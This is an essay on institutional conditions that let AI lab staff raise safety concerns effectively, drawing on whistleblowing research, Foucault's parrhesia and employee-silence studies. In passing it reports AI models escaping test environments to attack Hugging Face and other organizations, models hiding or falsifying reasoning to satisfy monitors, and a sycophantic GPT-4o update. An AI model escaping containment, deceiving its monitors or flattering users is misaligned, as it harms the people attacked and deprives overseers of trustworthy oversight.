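# Institutional conditions that let insiders criticize their own AI lab effectively

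## What internal criticism is and what it means for it to work

Internal criticism is an objection that a member of an organization raises with others inside it about the organization's conduct or decisions. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Criticism inside them is often about safety. An employee may think that a model is too dangerous to release, or that colleagues have tested it badly. Researchers who study workplaces call raising such a concern "voice" and withholding it "silence". Most of what they know comes from hospitals and engineering, where people argued with their superiors about safety long before AI labs existed.

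In one recent case, a concern reached top executives and still achieved nothing. Two OpenAI employees emailed them to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organizations. The New York Times saw the emails and broke the story, which Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels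 for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its development work.

The executives wrote back, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite right. But according to the employees, the executives never addressed whether the monitoring was good enough.

### The steps a concern has to pass

For internal criticism to work, someone first has to notice a problem and then say so, which is hard when the listener controls their pay and prospects (the Greeks called this kind of frank speech parrhesia). The criticism has to reach someone who will listen, judge whether it is right, and give an answer. Colleagues with doubts of their own will then watch closely how the lab treats the person who spoke up.

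A concern can fail at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one. A hotline helps someone who has noticed a problem and does not know whom to tell. It would have done little for the two OpenAI employees, who had already taken their concern to the top of the company, where it failed at the point when somebody had to judge it on its merits.

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli described an influential precursor to this sequence. They divided a whistleblowing case into four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organization decides whether to halt the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Different factors influence each decision. Clear evidence makes an observer more likely to see wrongdoing. Knowing where to complain and having another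 job to go to make them more likely to report it. An organization that depends little on the whistleblower may find it easiest to discredit them. Near and Miceli thought that every case goes through the four decisions in that order, though the cycle can repeat. Someone whose complaint to an internal office gets no result may then go to a newspaper, or file a new complaint about their own punishment.

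The scheme separates whether the critic is punished from how the organization handles the merits of the criticism. This seems right, since an organization can fix a problem and still get rid of the person who pointed it out. But the scheme has no step in which the organization answers the critic. That may not matter much with plain wrongdoing, because stopping it is a sufficient answer. When an employee thinks a model is dangerous and a manager thinks it is safe, an explanation may be most of what the employee can hope to get. They learn from it whether they missed something and whether to keep raising the concern.

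### Three tests of effective criticism

Criticism is effective if it reaches someone able to act on it, it gets a reasoned answer or changes a decision, and the speaker does not lose their position for making it.

The third test covers more than dismissal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts demotion, reduced responsibilities and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you" as retaliation. It exempts honest feedback and performance management. The exemption is fair, but most arguments about motive are likely to start there.

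None of the tests requires the lab to agree with the critic. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against these results and launched the update. It began a full rollback four days after the rollout started and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

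The testers' criticism did fairly well on the three tests. The decision-makers knew what the testers had said and had a reason for going the other way, and nothing suggests that any tester suffered for speaking up. OpenAI does not say whether anyone explained the decision to the testers, which would settle the second test. The testers also turned out to be closer to the truth than the metrics were, so a lab can give criticism a proper hearing and still decide wrongly. In other cases, which must be common, the criticism loses because the critic is mistaken. The testers' foresight was also limited, since nobody had named sycophancy as the problem and some of them were more worried about tone and style.

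A weakness of the second test is that a practised manager can give a reasonable-sounding answer to almost anything. A reasoned answer therefore has to address the objection. The executives' reply about the release schedule does not, because it explains why they were in a hurry but not whether anyone was watching the models. They could have replied that existing logs would catch a model trying to leave its test environment, a claim the two employees could then have checked.

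### Exit, voice and whistleblowing

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what members can do when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain in the hope of repairing it, which he calls voice. Members who feel loyalty to the organization put off leaving and try harder to fix it. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but if they do leave, the organization loses whoever cared most about the problem. AI researchers can often leave easily because they can find work elsewhere, and some recent resignations have drawn a good deal of attention. But someone who resigns over one model will no longer be inside the lab to see the next one.

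Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a form of voice. They defined it as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. Earlier scholars had disagreed about whether the complaint must go outside the organization, and Near and Miceli counted internal complaints too. Everyday English mostly reserves the word for going outside. The business-ethics group Ethical Systems also prefers a separate name for telling someone within the organization, which it uses as the title of *Internal Reporting*.

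Insiders usually raise concerns internally before they go outside. *AI Companies*, by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites a 2021 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that about three quarters of whistleblower award recipients had already tried to raise the matter within their organizations. Award recipients are an unusual group, since the commission pays only for information that produces results. Still, the figure is consistent with Ethical Systems' account that where organizations punish internal reporting, bad practices tend to get worse until somebody contacts the press or a government agency. A lab that dislikes public criticism therefore has a selfish reason to handle internal criticism well.

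### Misconduct reports and safety disagreements

Near and Miceli limited whistleblowing to reports of acts outside an organization's legitimate authority. They classed a member who dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one as engaged in "some other form of dissidence", which they did not discuss further. A large share of safety objections at AI labs probably belongs in this second category.

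Suppose an engineer finds that a team has recorded a required pre-release test as passed although nobody ran it. The engineer's complaint is a misconduct report, which alleges that someone has broken a law, a rule or a company policy. An investigator who knows little about machine learning can compare the record with the rule and reach a finding. The GPT-4o testers, by contrast, had the beginning of a safety disagreement, an objection that a decision is dangerous although it may break no rule. Their colleagues had followed the launch process. Settling the disagreement meant deciding how much weight to give an expert's hunch against good numbers, and honest people could disagree about that.

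Reports of misconduct and disputes about whether a model is dangerous need different processes. An investigator looking into misconduct needs independence and discretion. A dispute about danger needs technically able people to argue it in the open, and then someone with the authority to delay a launch. If a lab sends that dispute to an investigator, the investigator will probably find, correctly, that nobody violated a policy, which doesn't help settle whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI separates the two in its policy on raising concerns, asking staff to raise possible misconduct and to bring "AI Safety Concerns" forward when ordinary discussion has not dealt with them.

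Similarly, conventional legal protections might cover an employee who reports that a model violates existing law, but they might not easily cover one who warns of an unfamiliar catastrophe. Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, using the example of the risk from AI persuasion, which may not fit even under the broad heading of public health.

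The boundary between disagreeing with a decision and reporting a breach can move when a lab adopts new rules. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would treat problems of model behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence. Under a rule like that, a tester who sees colleagues approve a flattering model can report a breach, whereas before the tester could only pass on a bad feeling. Labs can turn many disagreements into rules this way, but only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The warning about monitoring could be either a disagreement or a report of a breach, depending on whether an OpenAI policy already required the monitoring that the two employees found missing.

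### Why insiders matter, and whom they can tell

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI and Anthropic hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. One proposal under discussion is to keep such models for use inside the company, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anyone can test a chatbot that is on sale, but almost no one except staff would see how these internal models behaved.

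Some of the warning signs are also hard to see from outside. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had at times hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. Outsiders without access to the model and its records cannot detect this or repeat tests on the model. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". The three had just lost their jobs at OpenAI and had an interest in saying so, but it is hard to see who else would notice the risks earlier. Independent evaluators narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders somewhat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give them ongoing access like an employee's, though the lab still chooses which evaluators to let in.

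People who work closely with a model can still disagree about it. Some of the insiders in Mills's account think researchers can solve the problem of control, while others want the companies to stop training new models, and no management could satisfy both groups.

At most labs, an employee with a concern will encounter a few institutions. The safety framework is the lab's published policy on severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety committee reviews risky decisions and either advises on them or makes them; OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and a Safety Advisory Group. The compliance team checks that staff follow the law and company rules, and often runs the reporting channel, a formal way to raise concerns outside the normal management chain. The board of directors oversees the chief executive and can usually replace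 them. These arrangements can change. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### What management has to worry about

Transformer, an AI news outlet generally friendly to whistleblowers, grants that executives "rightly fear" an unmanageable company and staff who release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and colleagues is partly about this. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they had followed the company's norms at the time. After they made the letter public, OpenAI replied in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, that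 an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Whoever is right, staff need to know a lot about a model to criticize it well, and that knowledge also puts them in a position to leak.

Managers also need decisions to be final. Near and Miceli described a dilemma in which a whistleblower may bring information that improves the organization, but condoning challenges to managers' right to decide may push it towards chaos. Launching a model takes many judgement calls, and the lab will not get much done if people can reopen every one they lose. Safety staff also benefit from final decisions, because otherwise colleagues could reopen a decision to delay a launch as easily as a decision to go ahead.

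Internal criticism can also be a false alarm, because the critic may lack information that managers have or may simply be wrong. Suppose one objection in twenty is correct. A lab that halts for every objection would halt needlessly nineteen times out of twenty, while a lab that overrules every objection would be right just as often, and its managers' record would look excellent until the correct objection came up. Neither policy is sensible. The lab needs a quick and easy way to tell correct objections from mistaken ones, and people in the same lab can disagree about how harmful each kind of mistake is.

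### The limits of comparison with other industries

Much of the evidence on how insiders can criticize their own institutions effectively comes from aviation, nuclear power and hospitals, where critics can usually point to an established requirement. A nurse who sees a surgeon skip a step can cite a written protocol, and an engineer at a nuclear plant can cite the terms of its license, which a regulator enforces.

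People at AI labs have fewer established standards and laws to cite. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and found that the industry had not settled on norms even for what to disclose. Two competent people can therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model passed. Regulation is also new. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was, according to Haykel, the first US state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers.

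The larger difference may be that it is harder to find out who was right. After a plane crash, investigators can often establish whether the engineer who objected was right. Nobody can do the same for a warning about a catastrophe that has not happened, and if the lab heeds the warning, nobody learns whether the harm would have come. Experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that policymakers cannot rely on observed harms alone and must also use modeling, simulation and historical comparison. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception. It vindicated the two OpenAI employees to some extent, although it is unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped it.

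Findings about people probably carry over best from other industries to AI labs. Labs also have bosses and subordinates, so whatever makes a junior doctor hesitate to speak up to a consultant is likely to affect a junior researcher too. Procedures carry over less well when they depend on an agreed standard for checking a decision. A lab can copy much of another industry's system for misconduct reports with little change, but for safety disagreements it will have to work out part of the standard during the disagreement.

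## Frank speech to the powerful: what the study of parrhesia says

The Greek word parrhesia, or frank speech, comes from roots that mean roughly "saying everything". The modern study of it owes most to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who worked on it in the last years of his life. *Discourse and Truth* (Foucault, 1983), six lectures given at Berkeley, traces the word through Greek tragedy and politics. Management scholars have since applied the idea to employees who tell a boss something unwelcome. This literature rests on old texts and single cases, so it is more useful for suggesting why criticism fails than for showing how often it does.

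### What counts as parrhesia

Foucault identified five features of parrhesia. The speaker is frank, saying what they think as plainly as they can and making it clear that the opinion is their own. What they say is true, and saying it puts them in danger. They criticize a listener who has more power than they do. They speak out of duty, although they could have kept quiet.

A grammar teacher who tells children the truth is not using parrhesia, because the teacher risks nothing, and a king generally cannot use it for the same reason. A father scolding his child is not using it either, because he is speaking to someone with less power, and neither is a prisoner who confesses under torture, because he has no choice. The risk can be mild. Foucault's examples include telling a friend that they are behaving badly, which may end the friendship. By that standard, parrhesia easily includes an engineer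 telling a research director that a model is not ready for release, when saying so may lose the engineer a place on the next project.

For Foucault, a frank speaker is right as well as sincere, and he reported finding no Greek text in which such a speaker doubts that they have the truth. The Greeks thought that good character guaranteed that the speaker had the truth, and they took courage as the sign of sincerity. Foucault regarded the question of how speakers can be certain they are right as a modern one. Nobody in a lab can avoid it, because an honest and brave researcher may have misread an evaluation. Ross (2008) made the more philosophical objection that the lectures treat truth as a positive value, which fits poorly, at least at first sight, with Foucault's earlier attacks on the idea that truth and power exclude each other. For practical purposes, it seems enough that the speaker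 believes the criticism and has some grounds for it, though somebody still has to find out whether it is true.

In lectures at the Collège de France shortly before his death in 1984, Foucault compared the frank speaker, or parrhesiast, with three other kinds of truth-teller. Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch (2016) summarize the contrast in *Whistleblowing, Parrhesia and the Contestation of Truth in the Workplace*. A prophet passes on someone else's message, usually a god's, and does so unclearly. A sage talks about the world in general, and an expert hands on technical knowledge. The parrhesiast speaks in their own name about particular people and a particular situation. All four differ from the flatterer, who tells the powerful what they like to hear. The orator Isocrates complained that the Athenian assembly habitually drove everyone except flatterers off the platform.

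Foucault insisted that one person can combine these roles. Most of what a safety researcher says at work is expert speech, such as reporting a model's score on a test. It becomes parrhesia when the researcher tells the director that, given this score, the launch date is a mistake. A lab can have plenty of experts who hardly ever say such things to its leaders.

### A promise from the king

In Euripides' play *The Bacchae*, a herdsman brings Pentheus, the king of Thebes, bad news about the women who have left the city to worship a new god. Messengers could be punished for bad news, and the herdsman fears the king's temper, so he first asks whether he may speak freely or should hold back. Pentheus tells him he has nothing to fear. Foucault called this a "parrhesiastic contract", in which a ruler who doesn't know the truth promises not to punish a powerless person for telling it.

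Pentheus's promise gets the herdsman to talk, but Foucault pointed out that it is only a moral obligation and "lacks all institutional foundation". Pentheus himself decides whether the herdsman has kept to its terms, and he would order any punishment. If the news made him angrier than he expected, the herdsman would need the promise most, but nobody could hold Pentheus to it. The promise also would not protect a messenger who had made an honest mistake. Pentheus says that anger should not fall on the innocent, and Foucault read the promise as good so long as the man told the truth.

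Pentheus keeps his promise not to punish the herdsman, but he ignores the herdsman's advice to welcome the god into the city. He calls out his soldiers instead, and the women tear him to pieces before the play ends. A contract of this kind can protect the speaker completely even when the criticism has no effect.

A promise not to punish frank speech can also go badly for the listener who makes it. In *Electra*, Queen Clytemnestra invites her daughter Electra to say what she thinks of her father's murder, and promises not to punish her. Electra asks whether her mother will listen first and take revenge afterwards. A few minutes later, Electra and her brother kill Clytemnestra. Foucault described this contract as a trap for the person who offered it. Executives have less to fear, but those who invite candor give up some control over what happens next. A frank memo can end up in a newspaper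 or a lawsuit, which gives managers a reason to hedge their promises.

Volkswagen made a modern offer of this kind after US regulators disclosed in September 2015 that it had violated the Clean Air Act. *The practice of parrhēsia and the transformation of managerial governmentality* (Weiskopf, 2023) cites press reports that Volkswagen's engineers had been afraid to tell management the truth, and that the company later offered some employees amnesty if they said what they knew. Volkswagen could have made that offer years earlier. Rulers tend to promise safety when they already want the information, but a person with an unwelcome warning usually has to speak before then.

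### The right to speak and the power to ignore

Athens also gave its citizens a formal right to speak, called isegoria. *Two Concepts of Freedom (of Speech)* (Bejan 2019) distinguishes this equal right to address the democratic assembly from parrhesia, a license to say what one pleased to whomever one pleased. A herald asked who wished to speak, and any citizen in good standing could go up to the platform. The city paid its poorest citizens to attend. Parrhesia had no such backing. Bejan calls it an "unstable privilege" that the weak enjoyed only as long as the powerful tolerated it. In Athens the powerful were usually the majority of citizens, who sometimes shouted speakers down or dragged them off the platform. According to Foucault, no law protected a frank speaker from retaliation. An Athenian could therefore have the right to address the assembly but no protection if it hated what he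 said.

A lab where anyone can question the chief executive at a weekly meeting has something close to isegoria, or equal speech, but the meeting may make it no safer to say that the chief executive's favorite project is dangerous. The lab may still benefit in other ways. *The Marketplace of Ideas and the Agora*, a study of the historian Herodotus, finds that he valued equal speech because it energized the Athenians, not because it led them to the truth.

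When kings replaced assemblies, frank speech became the duty of advisers at the royal court, and a ruler was judged by whether he could bear to hear it. Foucault concluded that the problem of parrhesia "arises under any form of government" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Parrēsia*, 2014). The political theorist Matthew Landauer gives part of the reason in *Dangerous Counsel* (2019), where he argues that the Athenian people and a tyrant could both punish their advisers while answering to nobody themselves. The book's first chapter, *Accountability and Unaccountability in Athenian Democracy*, quotes the historian Jennifer Tolbert Roberts, who wrote that a man could be "impeached for giving bad advice, but not for taking it". A citizen in Athens could prosecute an orator for making an illegal proposal, and the penalty could be death, but nobody could make the voters explain their votes.

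In an interview with Andy Fitch, Landauer described two occasions when this went wrong. One was in 415 BCE, when the general Nicias opposed an invasion of Sicily and tried to deter the assembly by stressing the enormous force it would need. The voters became even keener, and only a handful of the thousands of soldiers they sent came home. The voters may not have been solely to blame, since Lunbeck and Stone (2023) argue in *The Wise Adviser Trap* that the Greek historians show supposedly wise advisers, including Nicias, making disastrous decisions worse through personal attacks and flawed rhetoric.

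In 406 BCE, after a sea battle at Arginusae, an orator named Callixeinus proposed that the Athenian assembly try a group of generals together, in a single vote, for failing to rescue drowning sailors. Another politician, Euryptolemus, objected that this would be illegal. The crowd threatened him and shouted him down, and the city executed six of the generals. The Athenians later regretted the executions and blamed Callixeinus, who died an outcast.

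Landauer does not conclude that advisers should be free of consequences. Euryptolemus was trying to use a legal procedure for challenging bad advice, and a city without one would be easy to manipulate. The problem is that only one side has to give an account. A chief executive is not a tyrant, since a board can usually dismiss them and staff can leave. But an executive who overrules a safety objection may not have to explain the decision to anyone, while the objector has to defend the objection. A lab can make the executive give an account too by requiring a reasoned answer to the objection.

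### Reckless and ignorant frankness

The Greeks thought some frankness was bad. In Euripides' *Orestes*, a court of citizens debates whether to execute Orestes for killing his mother. One speaker has "a mouth like a running spring", relies on noise and bluster, and repeats arguments that someone else gave him. Euripides calls his boldness parrhesia, translated in Foucault's lectures as "ignorant outspokenness". He is still persuasive. A farmer who works his own land and seldom comes to the marketplace argues against him. Foucault took the scene as a sign that frankness and courage no longer seemed enough. A speaker also needed learning or experience, and an assembly that gave everyone the same right to speak had no way to tell who had it.

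Mere rudeness did not count as parrhesia in the good sense either. King Antigonus, who had lost an eye, sent his cook to invite the sophist Theocritus to court. Theocritus replied with a joke about being served up raw to a Cyclops, and the king had him killed. Foucault did not consider Theocritus a parrhesiast because the joke had no serious point.

The Greeks usually dealt with the reasonable worry about ignorant speakers by asking who the speaker was. Euripides makes the bad orator a foreigner by origin, and other writers wanted to reserve public speech for the best citizens. Foucault warned that most of the surviving texts come from people who distrusted democracy. Labs also judge speakers this way, for example when they believe a famous researcher over a new hire. Good character did not guarantee good advice, since the farmer in *Orestes* wanted to give Orestes a crown for killing his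 mother.

It seems better for the lab to judge the claim, and to protect the speaker even if the claim turns out to be wrong. If the lab protects only people who prove correct, a researcher who is 70 per cent sure that a model is dangerous has good reason to keep quiet.

### The courage to hear

Ancient stories about kings have one speaker and one listener. In a company, the person who hears a concern often has to take it to someone else. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg (2012), in *Can we organize courage?*, built their account of criticism at work around this need to pass concerns on. They argued that parrhesia takes courage from the listener too. They presented this as an extension of Foucault, but he had made much the same point about the listener in his final lectures, in a passage that Weiskopf quotes.

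Vandekerckhove and Langenberg start from what they call "me saying this". Suppose an employee tells a manager that a project has gone wrong. The manager can treat the remark as a claim and check whether it is correct or fits company policy. Or the manager can question the employee, asking whether they used the right form and who they are to say such a thing. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg thought both responses miss that the employee has taken a risk by speaking. Even if every factual claim in the criticism is wrong, nobody can undo the fact that someone made it.

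This would be a poor rule for handling safety concerns, because a lab has to know whether the claim is correct. Vandekerckhove and Langenberg accept that someone should examine it, but add that a refuted claim may still contain information. Some of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers were worried about the wrong thing, but their unease was still a good clue that there was a problem.

In a "parrhesiastic chain", a junior employee speaks frankly to a middle manager, who must then speak frankly to someone higher up, and so on to the chief executive or the board. Each person's job has a purpose, but each also has something personal to protect, such as a bonus or their standing with a superior. A manager who is unwilling to risk it tends not to listen to the criticism, because listening would oblige them to repeat it. The criticism then goes no further, even if the first speaker was brave.

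Vandekerckhove and Langenberg argued that formal procedures handle only the kinds of criticism their designers anticipated. A procedure sets out who may complain, about what, to whom and in what form, and the organization has a response ready for complaints that fit. Other criticism has no effect unless a listener is willing to depart from the procedure, which they called "disorganizing". Afterwards the organization settles down and writes new procedures, which will also leave some criticism uncovered.

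One of Vandekerckhove and Langenberg's three illustrations compares four sets of guidelines for company whistleblowing schemes. The International Chamber of Commerce, the British Standards Institute and the campaign group Transparency International advised companies to let many kinds of people report many kinds of concern. A European Union working party on data protection advised them to restrict who could report and to accept reports only about financial wrongdoing. An employee worried about a dangerous product could not report it under such a scheme. Even an anonymous hotline that takes any call depends on the categories its operators use to sort calls, and Vandekerckhove and Langenberg doubted, without offering data, that anybody goes back to read reports filed under "other".

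They also objected to conditions about the speaker's honesty and motives, arguing that these break up "me saying this". The objection seems right about motives but goes too far with honesty, because someone who knowingly files a false report is not being frank, so a rule against doing so doesn't restrict parrhesia.

In 2007 Langenberg interviewed eight people at a steel company. For more than two decades its management had encouraged staff to use a "rule-free space", in which anyone could raise almost any issue with a foreman and, if need be, with higher management. Most of those interviewed were proud of it and said that criticism was in the company's genes. The board was pleased with the summary of the findings, except for one employee's comment that the divisions caused delays by not exchanging information freely. The board dismissed the comment almost at once and asked for the employee's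 name, which the researcher refused to give. One comment from eight interviews is thin evidence, and nobody knows why the employee had not used the rule-free space. But the comment was mild, and the board's reaction suggests that the company was less open than it believed.

In the last example, the listener did pass a criticism on. In 2011 the only human-resources manager in the London headquarters of a communications technology firm said an employee had told the chief financial officer that the chief executive was sexually harassing her. The financial officer sent the employee to human resources, where the manager advised a formal grievance. When company lawyers and senior staff questioned the employee's credibility, the manager told the lawyers that she had herself heard the chief executive make crude sexual remarks, and that she would act if they did not. The manager thought the firm might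 pay the employee off and that she might lose her own job too. In the end the chief executive left and the manager kept her job.

Her courage mattered, but so did what she had heard herself. A middle manager at a lab who receives a warning about a model will often have no such independent knowledge, and may need time and technical help before they can repeat the warning with conviction. Procedures also helped more in this case than Vandekerckhove and Langenberg allow. The grievance process got the complaint to the lawyers, although it took someone acting outside her usual role to make them believe it.

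### Guido Strack at the publications office

Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch describe the case of Guido Strack, who tried both frank speech and the official route. Strack was a section leader at the European Union's publications office from 1995 to 2002. The office had hired a contractor to produce consolidated texts of European law, and Strack thought the work was inadequate from the start. After the contractor threatened to walk away, his superiors negotiated a change in its favor instead of imposing the penalties in the contract. Strack estimated the loss to the public at four million euros.

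In 2001 Strack told them directly that what they were doing was unacceptable and broke legal norms. His boss replied, more or less, that this was politics and Strack should keep out of it. By Strack's account, his superiors then stopped inviting him to meetings and moved his team away from the rest of the department.

In April 2002 the European Commission ordered its officials to report suspected fraud and promised to protect those who did. That July, Strack sent the EU's anti-fraud office an email with 101 pages of documents. He expected retaliation and wanted a record. The office opened a case in October 2002 and closed it in February 2004 without further action, having found "nothing more than commercial decisions in the context of a difficult contract". In 2005 Strack had to retire at 40.

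Weiskopf and Tobias-Miersch read the confrontation as parrhesia and the email as "institutionalized critique", meaning criticism made in a form and through a channel set by the organization. In their reading, the official route turned an intolerable situation into a case file and then protected the organization. They drew on one interview with Strack and official documents, and did not try to settle who was right about the contract.

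The publications office depended on the contractor to deliver the texts, so conceding money to keep it working could also have been defensible. Strack and the investigators may have disagreed about whether this was misconduct or only a decision he thought was bad, a distinction labs also struggle with. But the anti-fraud office's supervisory committee found the investigation unsatisfactory and questioned how little effort had gone into gathering evidence. This points to a poor investigation, which an institution can improve, but the boss who told Strack to keep out of politics was not following any procedure.

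### Does protection destroy frank speech?

Cases like Strack's raise a dilemma for anyone who designs such procedures. If frank speech requires risk, and protecting speakers removes that risk, then an organization that needs frank speech would prevent it by protecting the people who might speak.

Foucault's definition of parrhesia, or frank speech, requires the speaker to take a risk. *Parrhesia as Tragic Structure in Euripides' Bacchae* (2011) even calls parrhesia inherently tragic because it endangers the speaker. But Foucault's definition sets no minimum level of danger, and he counted the risk of annoying a friend as enough.

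Protection probably does not remove the risk of speaking frankly. Foucault said that Pentheus's promise to the herdsman was meant to limit the danger, but that the herdsman still needed courage. Strack's career ended even though the Commission had promised him protection. Even if a lab could never dismiss critics, it could not stop colleagues from resenting them or a director from failing to consult them.

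The weakest premise is that the organization needs parrhesia in Foucault's sense. Foucault was interested in how telling the truth affects the speaker, while a lab wants to know about its model. A log showing that nobody was monitoring a test is equally good evidence whether the engineer who found it was terrified or bored, so the lab doesn't need the engineer to be heroic.

Making criticism safer does have a drawback. The Greeks treated courage as evidence of sincerity, and a busy manager learns less from a complaint made without risk than from one for which somebody risked their job. But fear deters cautious people with good evidence, and it doesn't deter people like the blusterer in *Orestes*. A lab can ask critics to show in other ways that they are serious, for instance by setting out their evidence and saying what would change their minds.

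A different objection still stands, about the form of the speech rather than its risk. Foucault's speaker takes on the duty to speak freely, while the Commission ordered its officials to report and specified what to report and to whom. An organization that does this will mostly get the reports it asked for. Removing the protection would not help, but the lab could protect speakers whatever route their criticism takes, so that someone who raises a doubt informally with a colleague is as safe as someone who files an official report.

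### Four claims that evidence can test

Evidence from workplaces could test four claims in this scholarship. One is that a right to speak is not enough to make people speak. Bejan cites the orator Demosthenes, who complained that most members of the Athenian assembly never used theirs. If the claim is wrong, people whose employers openly invite criticism should mostly say what worries them.

Promises are also likely to fail when the person who makes them can take them back. Such promises still have some use, since the herdsman relied on one when he spoke. But staff will probably speak up more readily when someone other than their boss enforces the promise, and the boss's own assurances are most likely to fail when the news is worst.

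The idea of the parrhesiastic chain implies that listeners matter as much as speakers. If so, the same employees should speak up more under some managers than others, and training them to be braver should achieve little if their managers don't change.

The claim that procedures miss unexpected criticism is the hardest to test, because criticism that a procedure misses leaves few records. The steel company's board, for example, heard its employee's complaint only because an outside researcher happened to be asking questions. After an accident, researchers can still check whether the earlier warnings fitted any category in the reporting system.

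## Why people who see a problem keep quiet

People often keep quiet about problems at work, even when they think the problems matter. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The topics they avoided most were the poor performance of a colleague or superior (15 people) and problems with how the organization worked (14). One man at a non-profit said that when his group saw flaws in the research process, it generally didn't tell the project directors.

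Many of the interviewees feared that speaking up would harm them. Twelve worried about getting a label such as "troublemaker", eleven about damaging relationships they relied on, and nine about losing a job or a promotion. Eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Ten said that speaking up would change nothing, with remarks like "why bother". The counts are too close for their order to mean much, but people seem to have worried about looking difficult at least as much as about losing their jobs.

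Milliken and colleagues speculated that employees might trust a coworker labeled a troublemaker less and leave them out of discussions. The coworker would then get less help and do worse work, which would lead others to leave them out even more. This could happen without any manager deciding to punish anyone, so a rule against retaliation would be hard to apply.

Silence can also spread from one employee to another. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that coworkers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own bad experiences, and others from watching what happened to colleagues. One woman knew that someone else had complained to the boss and got nowhere, and concluded that she could only lose by trying. A lab's reply to one critic can therefore affect whether other employees speak up. Anyone at OpenAI who heard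 how executives answered the two employees' warning about monitoring would have had a reason not to raise a concern themselves.

The figure of 34 out of 40 can't be generalized to all workers, because the interviewees were volunteers from part-time business classes at one American university and knew that the study was about speaking to superiors. But the reasons they gave, fear and futility, also turn up in research on hospitals. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review of that research, lists two related beliefs among the main influences on whether staff speak up: how safe they think it is and whether they think it will work.

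### The decision in numbers

Milliken and colleagues compared the choice to speak up or keep quiet to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is. In an example with invented figures, an engineer at an AI lab thinks a launch is dangerous. If dismissed, the engineer would lose $2 million in unvested shares and expects to lose another $1 million in later earnings. They put the chance of dismissal for objecting at 2 per cent, so the expected cost of speaking up is 2 per cent of $3 million, or $60,000.

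The engineer thinks the objection has a 1 per cent chance of changing the launch. They would give up $1 million of their own money to change it, so the expected benefit of objecting is $10,000, and they keep quiet.

The engineer's worry about money is realistic. Transformer has pointed out that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it dismissed them. A lab that wanted to hear from the engineer could try to change several of the numbers:

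| Change | Expected cost of speaking | Expected benefit | Does the engineer speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Halve the chance of dismissal, to 1 per cent | $30,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Let dismissed staff keep their shares | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Do both | $10,000 | $10,000 | Could go either way |
| Raise the chance of changing the launch to 10 per cent | $60,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

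The largest change comes from making the objection more likely to work. Cutting the risk of dismissal by one percentage point is worth $30,000 to the engineer, while raising the chance of success by one point is worth $10,000. But the lab has only two points of risk to remove, and it has much more room to raise the chance of success. If that chance rises above 6 per cent, the engineer will speak up.

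This result depends on the starting numbers. If the engineer put the chance of dismissal at 20 per cent, the objection would need more than a 60 per cent chance of success to be worth making, and the lab should deal with the fear first. But reducing the fear may not be enough. Even with no risk, the engineer would stand to gain only $10,000, and might not think that worth a few unpleasant weeks of argument.

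The lab can raise the odds without giving in to mistaken objections if it has someone competent examine every objection, so that the outcome depends more on whether the objection is right. An engineer could then expect much better odds than 1 per cent, but only with good evidence.

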